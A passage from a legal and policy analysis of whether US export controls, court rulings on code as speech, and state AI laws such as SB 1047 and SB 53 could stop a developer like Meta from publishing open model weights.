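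A letter on Wednesday could also disrupt the preparations. Meta published Muse Spark Open through several services, and if those companies need the files before the public gets them, Meta has to transfer them privately. The exclusion covers manuscripts and datasets on their way to journal editors, researchers and conference organisers, but it doesn't mention hosting companies. Meta's foreign engineers would be a more immediate problem, because letting them work with the weights would probably be a deemed export, unless a court decided that weights are more like object code. Meta might have to take them off the model within hours.

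For these reasons the letter would probably delay the release even if its legal basis was weak. Anthropic gave up paying customers in an evening rather than disobey, and Meta would lose less by postponing a launch. The government may not need to send a letter. In June 2026 the White House set up a "voluntary" review of new models, which HSF Kramer describes as backed by the threat of export controls. The firm also cites reports that officials persuaded OpenAI to stagger its release of GPT-5.6.

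Meta might find it harder than Anthropic did to get a similar order lifted. Anthropic could offer a better classifier because every request to Fable passes through its servers. Meta can't force people who download a model to use a classifier with it, and those people can fine-tune away any refusals Meta trains into the weights. If Commerce was worried about a particular dangerous ability, Meta might have to remove that ability or keep the model closed.

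Meta published Muse Spark Open four months after the Anthropic order, so Commerce did not prevent that release. But the regulations would allow the bureau to keep such an order private, so the public might not know if another company had postponed a model because of a letter.

### A letter the day after

By Friday, § 734.7 excludes the weights from the regulations, assuming Meta's licence doesn't prevent the exclusion from applying. Commerce then has no jurisdiction under those rules over what the letter restricts.

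Such an order would also arrive too late to contain the files. If Commerce had sent Meta a letter the moment Meta posted Muse Spark Open, and had given it the same 90 minutes it gave Anthropic, one person with a gigabit connection could have downloaded over four fifths of the 8-bit version, or all of a 4-bit version, in that time. Busy servers would slow the downloads, but a few people with fast connections would be enough to spread the files.

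The bureau could change the rule. It has made two exceptions to the published exclusion, according to the text at eCFR. It still controls published encryption software unless the software meets certain conditions, and it still controls files posted online that a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The gun exception is the closer precedent because it covers files that anyone can feed into a machine to do something dangerous, and a file of weights is a little like that. A similar exception for frontier weights would close the loophole that Meta could use on Wednesday, though courts might object on free-speech grounds. It would matter less on Friday. Commerce could order Meta and American hosting companies to stop supplying foreigners, but the copies already downloaded would remain.

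The Treasury might also use its sanctions powers, which already cover some cloud services for Russia. But the law behind them contains the Berman Amendment, which bars controls on "informational materials". Harvard Law Review compares this limit to the published exclusion and considers sanctions law an even weaker basis than export controls for an order like the one against Anthropic. Legion argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials. That argument would be at least as strong for weights that anyone can download.

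### Licences that restrict hosting or copying

The exclusion applies only if there are no "restrictions upon its further dissemination", and many open-weight licences contain restrictions of some kind. If any restriction counted, Commerce could argue that Meta never published its models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security partly answered this in its 2016 rule, when it explained that the relevant restrictions do not include copyright protections. That must be right, because the rule treats material in public libraries as published, and most of the books there are under copyright. Material can also count as published if people have to pay for it, as long as anyone who wants a subscription can buy one.

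| Terms of the release | Published under § 734.7? |
|---|---|
| Anyone may download, copy and sell the model (Muse Glimmer's Apache licence) | Almost certainly |
| Anyone may download it, but large firms need permission to sell access (Muse Spark Open) | Probably |
| Anyone may download it, but nobody may pass on copies | Unclear |
| The developer chooses who gets the files (the first LLaMA, before the leak) | Probably not |

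As journalists have described it, the hosting clause for Muse Spark Open limits who may sell answers from the model. It requires large cloud companies to get Meta's agreement before selling access, but it doesn't prevent anyone else from downloading the weights. The list of prohibited uses is also a poor argument for Commerce, because it limits what people may do with the model, not who can have it.

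A licence that forbade people to pass on copies would be much harder to judge. Commerce would call the ban a restriction on further dissemination, and the developer would reply that it is only using a copyright owner's ordinary right to control copying, which the bureau said is not such a restriction. Copyright may not protect weights, because they come out of an automated training process. If it doesn't, the ban would rest on contract alone, and Commerce would have the better argument.

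Another commenter on the 2015 proposal pointed out that the definition doesn't seem to address information posted by someone other than its owner. The bureau agreed in its 2016 rule and said that other laws deal with such cases. It is therefore uncertain whether a closed model's weights would remain under export control if a thief posted them.

A company that keeps more commercial control over its weights has a weaker claim to have published them. Meta could strengthen its claim by dropping the hosting clause and giving up any fees it might collect from hosting companies, so Commerce could not rely on the clause for long. No court is known to have decided how § 734.7 applies to model weights released under any of these licences.

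### The control on closed weights

Commerce had tried a more orderly approach before the Anthropic letter. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with exports of advanced chips but also created a control on weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the new category, ECCN 4E091, as covering the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". (An ECCN, or Export Control Classification Number, identifies an entry on the list of controlled items. "Dual-use" means useful for both civilian and military purposes.)

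The rule exempted open-weight models. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* describes these as models whose weights are freely available to the public. According to Reddie, they were exempted because nobody can contain the distribution of weights after publication. The wording seems to leave the same gap in timing. A model that Meta plans to publish is not yet freely available, so if it were powerful enough, its weights would apparently be controlled until release.

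Published models also affected the control on closed ones. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the category left out any model that took fewer operations to train than the most advanced published model. Suppose the most advanced open-weight model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and another company's closed model took 4 × 10²⁶. The closed model could fall under the control. If Meta then published a model that took 5 × 10²⁶, the closed model's weights would drop out of the category. Restricting a model achieves little when a better one is freely available, but training operations measure capability only roughly, and a closed model trained more efficiently might be more dangerous than the published one.

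On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the official in charge of the bureau told enforcement staff not to enforce it. The rescission was only planned, although many accounts, including *Harvard Law Review*'s, say that Commerce rescinded the rule. Commerce told the GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until a formal rulemaking was complete. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO accepted that the planned rescission was not yet final, but found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

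Commerce sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). As of mid-2026, the bureau still had not formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and was not enforcing it, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026).

Commerce restricted Fable and Mythos by private letter while a control on closed weights remained unused in the regulations. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, pointed out this contrast to ChinaTalk. He said the Biden administration had generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because of the effect on business inside the United States. The Trump administration's letter had no such exemption at first, so it affected Anthropic's own staff.

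Enforcing ECCN 4E091 would give Commerce a firmer basis for restricting transfers of closed weights. It would not settle whether answering a prompt is an export, and it would not cover weights a company has already published.

### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place where a regulator can affect many people by controlling a few.

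The obvious way to stop a release is to act against the developer while it holds the only copies. Later measures are weaker. If the bureau amended § 734.7, it could pressure American hosting companies, but foreign sites could keep distributing the files. Commerce already restricts exports of advanced chips, which makes it harder for some foreign companies to train models or run them for millions of people. But four desktop Macs can run Muse Spark Open, so chip controls would do little to keep it from a foreign intelligence agency. These controls affect how widely somebody can use published weights more than whether Meta publishes them.

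The Anthropic order may have made open weights more attractive abroad. At a June lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned that an America able to "turn off the switch" overnight would harm its own AI companies as well as their customers. National Law Review points out that Chinese open-weight models have no American off switch, although using them brings legal risks. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises American policy as unpredictable and adds that restricting a model just before its release doesn't slow the development of the next one. Foreign customers who fear another sudden shutdown have good reason to prefer a model that runs on their own machines, and Meta can offer one only if it continues to publish weights.

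In the autumn of 2026, lawyers were still discussing restrictions on open weights as a possibility. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considered how the government should design a licensing system for weights, given that nobody knows whether the Constitution protects them as speech. A week later, on 4 November, Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Their questions suggest that no general ban was in force by then, but a narrower control or another private letter could still have existed.

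## Court cases on whether publishing code is protected speech

If the US government ordered Meta not to publish a model, Meta could argue that the order violated the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". No court is known to have ruled on whether model weights count as speech. But judges have ruled on an article about the hydrogen bomb, encryption programs, a tool for unlocking DVDs and files for printing guns, and both sides would cite those cases.

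### Prior restraint and levels of scrutiny

A court first decides whether the First Amendment covers an activity. If it doesn't, the government can regulate the activity on almost any reasonable ground. If it does, the government can still win, but it has to justify the restriction, and the level of scrutiny determines how strong the justification must be.

Strict scrutiny applies mainly when the government restricts speech because of its content. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the restriction is narrowly tailored, which usually means that no milder measure would work. Few restrictions meet this standard. Intermediate scrutiny applies when the government regulates something other than the message and incidentally burdens speech. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) describes the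 usual test, which comes from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card. Under that test, the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it may burden speech no more than that interest requires. Later courts have read this last requirement loosely, so the government doesn't have to pick the mildest measure available.

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before publication, rather than punishment afterwards. American courts presume that such bans are invalid. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart voted against the government because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

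A licensing system can also be a prior restraint, because nobody may publish until an official agrees. Maryland used to require cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court reversed his conviction. It held that a censor must, within a short, fixed time, either grant the licence or go to court. The court must then decide promptly, and the government has to prove that the film is unprotected. Without these safeguards, officials could suppress a film by delaying their decision.

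### The hydrogen-bomb article

In March 1979, Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, barred the political magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from unclassified sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly lets it ask a court for such an order. It had no comparable statute in the Pentagon Papers case. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help another country build a bomb sooner and that a mistaken decision to allow publication could not be undone.

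The order lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *United States v. Progressive* is a weak precedent because no appeals court reviewed it. But it is probably the closest match to an order against a frontier model, because it involved technical information that might enable a catastrophe and that nobody could take back once it was published. An order against Meta could also end the way this one did, since it would lose most of its point as soon as a Chinese company published an equally capable model.

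### Encryption code

In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software like a weapon, so publishing it abroad required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him share either the program or the academic paper that described it, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024).

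In 1999, Bernstein won in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. It also found that the licensing rules lacked the *Freedman* safeguards, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for deciding some applications, and rejected applicants couldn't get a court to review the decision. One judge dissented, calling encryption source code a building tool.

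The majority did not say whether machine-readable object code was also speech. The full Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but never reheard it. Rozenshtein says the government settled, while Judge Krause (2026) says in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the rehearing became moot. Either way, the opinion is not binding, although lawyers have cited it ever since for the slogan "code is speech".

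*Junger v. Daley* (2000) still binds federal courts in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work, but export rules restricted this. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate. Because source code also makes computers do things, the court told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny to the export rules. It did not decide whether the rules would meet that standard.

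These cases help Meta less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. Bernstein and Junger wrote their programs by hand in a language that other programmers could read. Meta's equivalent would be the source code that trains or runs a model, rather than its weights. The government could let Meta publish that code and its research papers and still keep the model from spreading, because an outsider would need enormous computing power to reproduce the weights.

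### The DVD case

The film industry encrypts DVDs to prevent copying. Eric Corley, who published a hackers' magazine, posted a program that unlocked them, and the studios sued him under a copyright law that bans distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the First Amendment covered the program but upheld an order barring Corley from posting it or linking to it. The court said the law applied because of the program's ability to unlock DVDs, which was not speech.

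As Krause explains, the Second Circuit distinguished between the audiences a programmer can address through code. Instructions to a computer are never protected. Code that reaches an ordinary user may be protected, depending on whether it engages the user's mind; clicking a button to start the program isn't enough. Code exchanged between programmers who can understand it is speech, and the court treated object code the same as source code in that setting.

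One file of model weights could fall into all of these categories. It determines how a computer transforms numbers, provides a customer with a working chatbot, and gives a researcher something to examine. The government would argue that it was restricting only the file's function. Corley lost even though his program could also teach a programmer about DVD encryption.

### Printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2013 the State Department made it take the files down under the rules on arms exports. The company sued and asked the court to let it publish the files during the case. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, refused, two to one. The majority reasoned that files posted during the case would stay online forever, while a temporary ban would harm the company only temporarily.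 It didn't decide whether the files were speech. The dissenting judge relied partly on *Corley*.

The federal government settled in 2018, and within weeks New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company. In November the state made it a crime to give such files to anyone in New Jersey without a gunmaker's licence. The company sued in New Jersey too. It has published the files online again since 2020, but it screens the people who ask for them and turns away unlicensed New Jersey residents.

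The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled on 12 February 2026. Krause wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment can cover code, but doesn't cover purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use for expression. To decide whether particular code is covered, a court should look at:

- its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it;
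- who is communicating with whom, or with what machine;
- what the code is for;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Krause rejected the comparison with musical scores because playing music is always expressive and a score can't perform a task by itself. She instead compared code to aeronautical charts, which other courts have treated as products, like compasses, even though they convey information.

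The company lost because its complaint barely explained what the files did or what ideas they conveyed. It had declined a chance to add details. The court therefore did not decide whether the gun files were speech, and did not consider prior restraint or the level of scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) took the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protection for their code, if they can persuade a judge that it is expressive. That reading may be generous, because Meta would have to prove that its code is expressive, while under *Junger* it could have assumed this, at least for source code.

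The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, and in August Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take it. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about at what point a judge should consider what code does. The Sixth Circuit considers it when judging the government's justification, while the Third considers it earlier, when deciding whether the government needs to give one. According to the petition, a federal court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's approach two weeks after the ruling. The state's response was due by 11 September, according to the Supreme Court's docket page for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

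Meta could probably sue the federal government in California, where it has its headquarters, or in Washington, but neither place has a binding precedent on weights. California is in the Ninth Circuit, which withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion. In 2022 the appeals court in Washington wrote that the First Amendment protects writing and communicating code, but the government had conceded the point in that case.

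### Are weights speech?

First Amendment protection could depend on whether a company is publishing a model's algorithms, which are the instructions a computer follows, or its weights, which are the data it applies them to. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms but not the weights. Paradis takes nearly the opposite view, that laws aimed at a language model's weights should face strict scrutiny, while most algorithms merit intermediate scrutiny at best.

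Paradis's argument starts with the training text, which is speech. People choose that text and decide how much each part should count. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is expressive, and Paradis sees no reason why that protection should end when a developer encodes the collection as numbers. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, he points out, would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC. He limits the argument to language models, so it doesn't cover, for example, a model trained to play Go.

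Opponents reply that no human writes the weights or can read them. Rozenshtein prints the source code of a toy model next to a list of its weights. A beginning Python programmer can follow the code, but even an expert can't tell what the numbers mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. Paradis answers that this is true of almost anything in digital form. Nobody can tell what a photograph shows by reading the data in its file, yet the First Amendment still protects photographs.

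A weakness of the comparison is that a photograph's file always produces the picture the photographer chose, while a model can produce millions of answers that its developers never saw and would reject. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT choosing Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that everyone at OpenAI might reject. Paradis concedes that weights don't convey a particular idea in the way a sentence does, but notes that the Supreme Court protects music, which doesn't convey one that way either.

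His argument is strongest against a law that controls which opinions a model can output. Chinese regulators check whether models' outputs match approved political views, and an American law that required the same check would clearly be aimed at expression. The argument is much weaker against an order based on a model's ability to break into computers, because Meta would not be expressing a view of the world by training a model that can steal passwords.

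Meta could also argue, correctly, that researchers study published weights to learn how models work. This would give the company the kind of evidence that Defense Distributed failed to provide. But the law professor Orin Kerr objected to similar reasoning in *Junger*. He wrote that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand somebody the padlock, and that by that logic every object is speech about itself. Researchers mostly explain their findings in papers, and an order against publishing the weights need not affect those papers. Meta would reply that other researchers need the same weights to check the findings.

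Another argument is that the government would be restricting publication itself, because Meta could still run the model on its own servers and would break the law only by giving the weights to others. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech. Defense Distributed relied on that sentence, but Krause replied that it wasn't part of the Court's holding, and that the law in *Sorrell* failed because it discriminated against certain views. In her view, the purpose of distributing the information also matters. Most people would download Muse Spark Open to use it, which suggests that releasing it is more like distributing a product than publishing ideas.

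Even Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. He says the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game by calling its object code unprotected, because people have a right to play the game. A ban on weights might likewise violate the rights of people who need them to use a model, though he notes that most users can reach one through the cloud. He also thinks intermediate scrutiny would apply if someone published weights to protest regulation. Salib, a law professor who argues that AI outputs aren't protected speech, takes a similar middle position. He compares AI to a loudspeaker. The government can regulate loudspeakers, but because people use them to speak, the regulations still have to pass a First Amendment test, though a less demanding one.

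A court might well reach this middle position without deciding whether weights are speech. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and found the government's security reasons sufficient.

### A licence with speech protections

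Vagle argues that any licensing scheme for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible because a scheme without them could fail just when the government needs it, if the courts later decide that weights are speech. If the courts decide otherwise, including the protections will only have made the procedure fairer than it had to be.

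*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* suggests modelling AI licences on the way American agencies approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. Those agencies can take years, which would be hard to defend for speech. A scheme that followed *Freedman* might give the agency 30 days to test a model and 5 more to grant a licence or sue, and then give a judge 30 days to rule. The developer would have an answer within

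30 + 5 + 30 = 65 days,

apart from appeals, and the agency would have to prove its case. The June 2026 order gave Anthropic 90 minutes and no hearing. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

Short deadlines are riskier for weights than for films. If testers find something alarming on day 29 and need another month, the agency must either go to court with incomplete evidence or allow a release that it can't reverse. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring developers to submit models before they are finished. It also might not need to provide every safeguard required in *Freedman*. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for events in public parks did not need all of them, because officials weren't judging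 what anyone planned to say. Officials still needed clear standards, and applicants still needed a way to challenge a refusal in court. If judges treat a cybersecurity licence the same way, Vagle's approach would provide more safeguards than the Constitution requires.

### An order against one named model

Suppose Meta plans to publish the weights of an invented model called Muse Next, and Congress has passed a law that lets a federal agency block dangerous releases. Government testers train away the model's refusals and then test it on 50 simulated company networks. It takes control of 30 without human help, compared with 8 for the best open-weight model already available. The agency forbids Meta to publish the weights for 180 days, and Meta sues. The agency still lets Meta sell access through its API, publish papers and source code, and share the weights with vetted researchers.

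If the court decides that weights aren't speech, Meta's First Amendment claim fails. Meta could still argue that the agency misread the law or treated the company unfairly.

Under intermediate scrutiny the agency would probably win. Protecting hospitals and power grids from attack is a substantial interest, and the order is based on what the model does to a network, not on its opinions. Meta can still publish its ideas. Its best argument would be that the order won't help, since the government has to show that a restriction will reduce a real harm in a direct and material way. The agency's answer would be the difference between the two models:

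30/50 − 8/50 = 60% − 16% = 44 percentage points.

Here a measure of marginal risk would be evidence in a constitutional case.

Strict scrutiny would make the result much less certain. The government's interest would still be compelling, so the argument would be about less restrictive alternatives. Meta might offer to give security teams the model 60 days before everyone else so they could find and fix flaws. The agency would need evidence that this wasn't enough, perhaps because many hospitals take longer than that to update their systems. Meta would also call the order a prior restraint. It would cite Stewart's 1971 opinion to argue that a simulation can't show that attacks will "surely result", because real networks have staff who notice intruders. The agency would rely on Warren's reasoning in the *Progressive* case that a grave and irreversible harm can justify acting on less certain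 evidence. Paradis notes that the government has sometimes passed strict scrutiny in national-security cases. A 180-day order with evidence this strong might also pass, but it would be close.

Small changes to the facts could change the result:

| Change to the example | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company publishes a model that takes over 29 networks | The order probably fails, because it now prevents very little | The order fails |
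| The ban has no end date | It may survive if the agency must review it regularly | It probably fails |
| Meta can't see or challenge the test results | The order is in doubt | It probably fails |
| The order also covers Meta's research paper | The court would probably apply strict scrutiny to that part | That part almost certainly fails |
| Officials also object to the model's political answers | The court would probably switch to strict scrutiny | The order almost certainly fails |

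Meta might not get a final ruling in time to matter. New Jersey first threatened Defense Distributed in July 2018, and the Third Circuit ruled more than seven and a half years later, partly because the courts spent years disputing where to hear the case. Meta would therefore ask for permission to publish while the lawsuit continued. The agency would repeat the Fifth Circuit's 2016 argument that publication is permanent, while a delay is only temporary. Meta could reply that courts treat even a short loss of free speech as irreparable, and that 180 days is a large part of a frontier model's commercial life. If the judge sided with the agency at that stage, the order would probably expire before any appeals court decided whether it was lawful.

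## American bills and the White House exemption for open models

A court can review an order blocking a release only if an official has the legal power to issue one. By December 2026, no American statute gave an agency general power to approve or refuse the publication of model weights. California came closest in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill that would have made some releases illegal, but the governor vetoed it. State laws passed since then mostly require developers to disclose information. The White House has reportedly exempted open-weight models even from voluntary tests.

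### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, applied only to very large models. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and used computing worth more than $100 million. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1, its best model at the time, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives

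6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is less than half the threshold. Muse Spark Open might fall below it too. That model uses 42 billion weights for each token, so to reach the threshold Meta would have had to train it on

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 42 × 10⁹) ≈ 400 trillion tokens,

about 25 times as many as Llama 3.1. Reinforcement learning and other later training add to the count, so this doesn't prove that the model is exempt. But later American bills use the same figure of 10²⁶, and the same doubt applies to them.

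Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted version and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, so a duty to shut down every copy would have outlawed open weights. The final text therefore limited the duty to training runs and copies "controlled by a developer". Meta, for example, would have needed to be able to shut down the model only on its own servers.

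The bill restricted open weights mainly by banning developers from making a model publicly available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included a weapon that caused mass casualties and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The ban covered both open and closed models, but developers would have found it harder to comply when releasing weights openly, because they also had to test what people could do by modifying the model.

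Meta could not have relied much on the argument that other models were just as dangerous. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models. If two companies had each trained a model above the threshold and both models gave the same dangerous instructions, neither company could have defended itself by pointing to the other's model. This is a marginal-risk test with a fixed baseline, so one dangerous release doesn't make the next one look acceptable.

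The bill would have let the state's Attorney General sue for damages and penalties. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for repeated violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million. The Attorney General could also have asked a judge for an injunction, the only part of the bill that could have kept weights private against the company's will.

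But the bill gave the state little evidence to use before a release. A developer could send its first statement of compliance, including its assessment of possible harms, up to 30 days after making the model public. Until then, the Attorney General would have had the safety protocol and perhaps a tip from an employee, whom the bill protected from retaliation. If the developer had released the weights openly, the assessment might have arrived too late for the Attorney General to use.

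### Meta's objections and the veto

In a letter to Wiener in June 2024, Meta argued that the bill would discourage open releases because it held the original developer responsible for what other people did with a model. Meta also wanted the federal government to set the rules.

Wiener replied that he had already changed the bill to meet such concerns by limiting the shutdown duty. Later amendments moved responsibility for some modified models to whoever modified them. Under the final text, anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Wiener also pointed out that people harmed by a product could already sue its maker under ordinary negligence law.

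The amendment on fine-tuning helped Meta less than it might seem. It would have covered a large company that built its own product on Llama, but not someone who removed a model's refusals. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 study of filtered training data, took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The bill's threshold is 2.5 million times higher, so Meta would have remained responsible for practically every malicious version. (The definition of a modified copy seems to contain a drafting slip, since read literally it leaves out fine-tuned copies that cost less than $10 million. A court might have had to decide whether the legislature meant that.)

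Still, Meta exaggerated if it meant the bill made open release impossible. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that nobody would misuse their models. A company that had attacked its own model before publishing it, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss, would have had a good defence.

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. This is a reason to write a different law, perhaps one that covers more models, but it has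 little bearing on whether Meta should publish weights. Overriding the veto would have required 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

### The state laws that passed

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deploying it, so the same rules apply to open and closed releases.

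SB 53 could stop a release indirectly, because it makes a company's own promises enforceable. If Meta's framework forbids the open release of a high-risk model and Meta releases one anyway, it breaks the law. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, and Meta will spend that much on data centres and equipment about every four minutes in 2026, even at the lower end of its forecast. Meta can also change its framework before the release, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change.

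New York's legislature had gone further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the bar and brought the act close to SB 53. In New York, as in California, legislators had voted to prohibit dangerous releases and the governor kept the prohibition out of law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

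*A View from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes independent third-party audits as the main difference between Illinois's SB 315 and the similar transparency laws in California and New York. An auditor could embarrass Meta by reporting that it broke its own rules, but that doesn't give the auditor the power to refuse a release.

| Law | Can it forbid a release? | Are open weights treated differently? |
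|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | Only in the shutdown duty, which leaves out copies the developer doesn't control |
| SB 53, California | Only if the release breaks the developer's own framework | No |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York | No general ban; mainly disclosure and reporting | No |
| SB 315, Illinois | No general ban; disclosure and audits | No separate rule reported |

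### Attempts to override the states

Technology companies have tried to replace these laws with one national rule. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some broadband funding for states with "onerous" ones.

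In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws already conflict with federal rules and so have no effect. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law, and its director has said the same about the president (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). EPIC is right on the basic point, because an executive order can't repeal a state statute. To override a state law, the federal government needs either an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with existing federal law.

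Political pressure alone can stop a state AI bill. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. Fiefia plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). A state that tried to forbid Meta's releases could expect at least as much resistance from the White House, since Fiefia's bill required only disclosure.

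### Monitoring, encouragement and voluntary tests

Federal policy has moved from monitoring open-weight models to promoting them. The NTIA's 2024 report, written under President Biden, recommended that the government monitor open models and keep the option of restricting them later. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated the choice between open and closed release as the developer's. It asked agencies to create a supportive environment for open models, partly on the grounds that they could become global standards in business and research.

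The government became more cautious about the most capable models in 2026, after Anthropic warned in April that its Mythos model was very good at finding software vulnerabilities. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the catastrophic risks of AI. It outlined a voluntary programme in which companies would submit their most advanced models for government review, according to The Straits Times. The order did not require anyone to get permission before publishing weights.

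### The exemption of 4 August

On 4 August, White House officials met staff from several AI companies to discuss the rules for these tests. Reports of what the officials said about open models rely entirely on unnamed sources. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people for the decision to exempt open models and five for the meeting, which Meta staff attended. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cite three people. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times cites people familiar with the matter.

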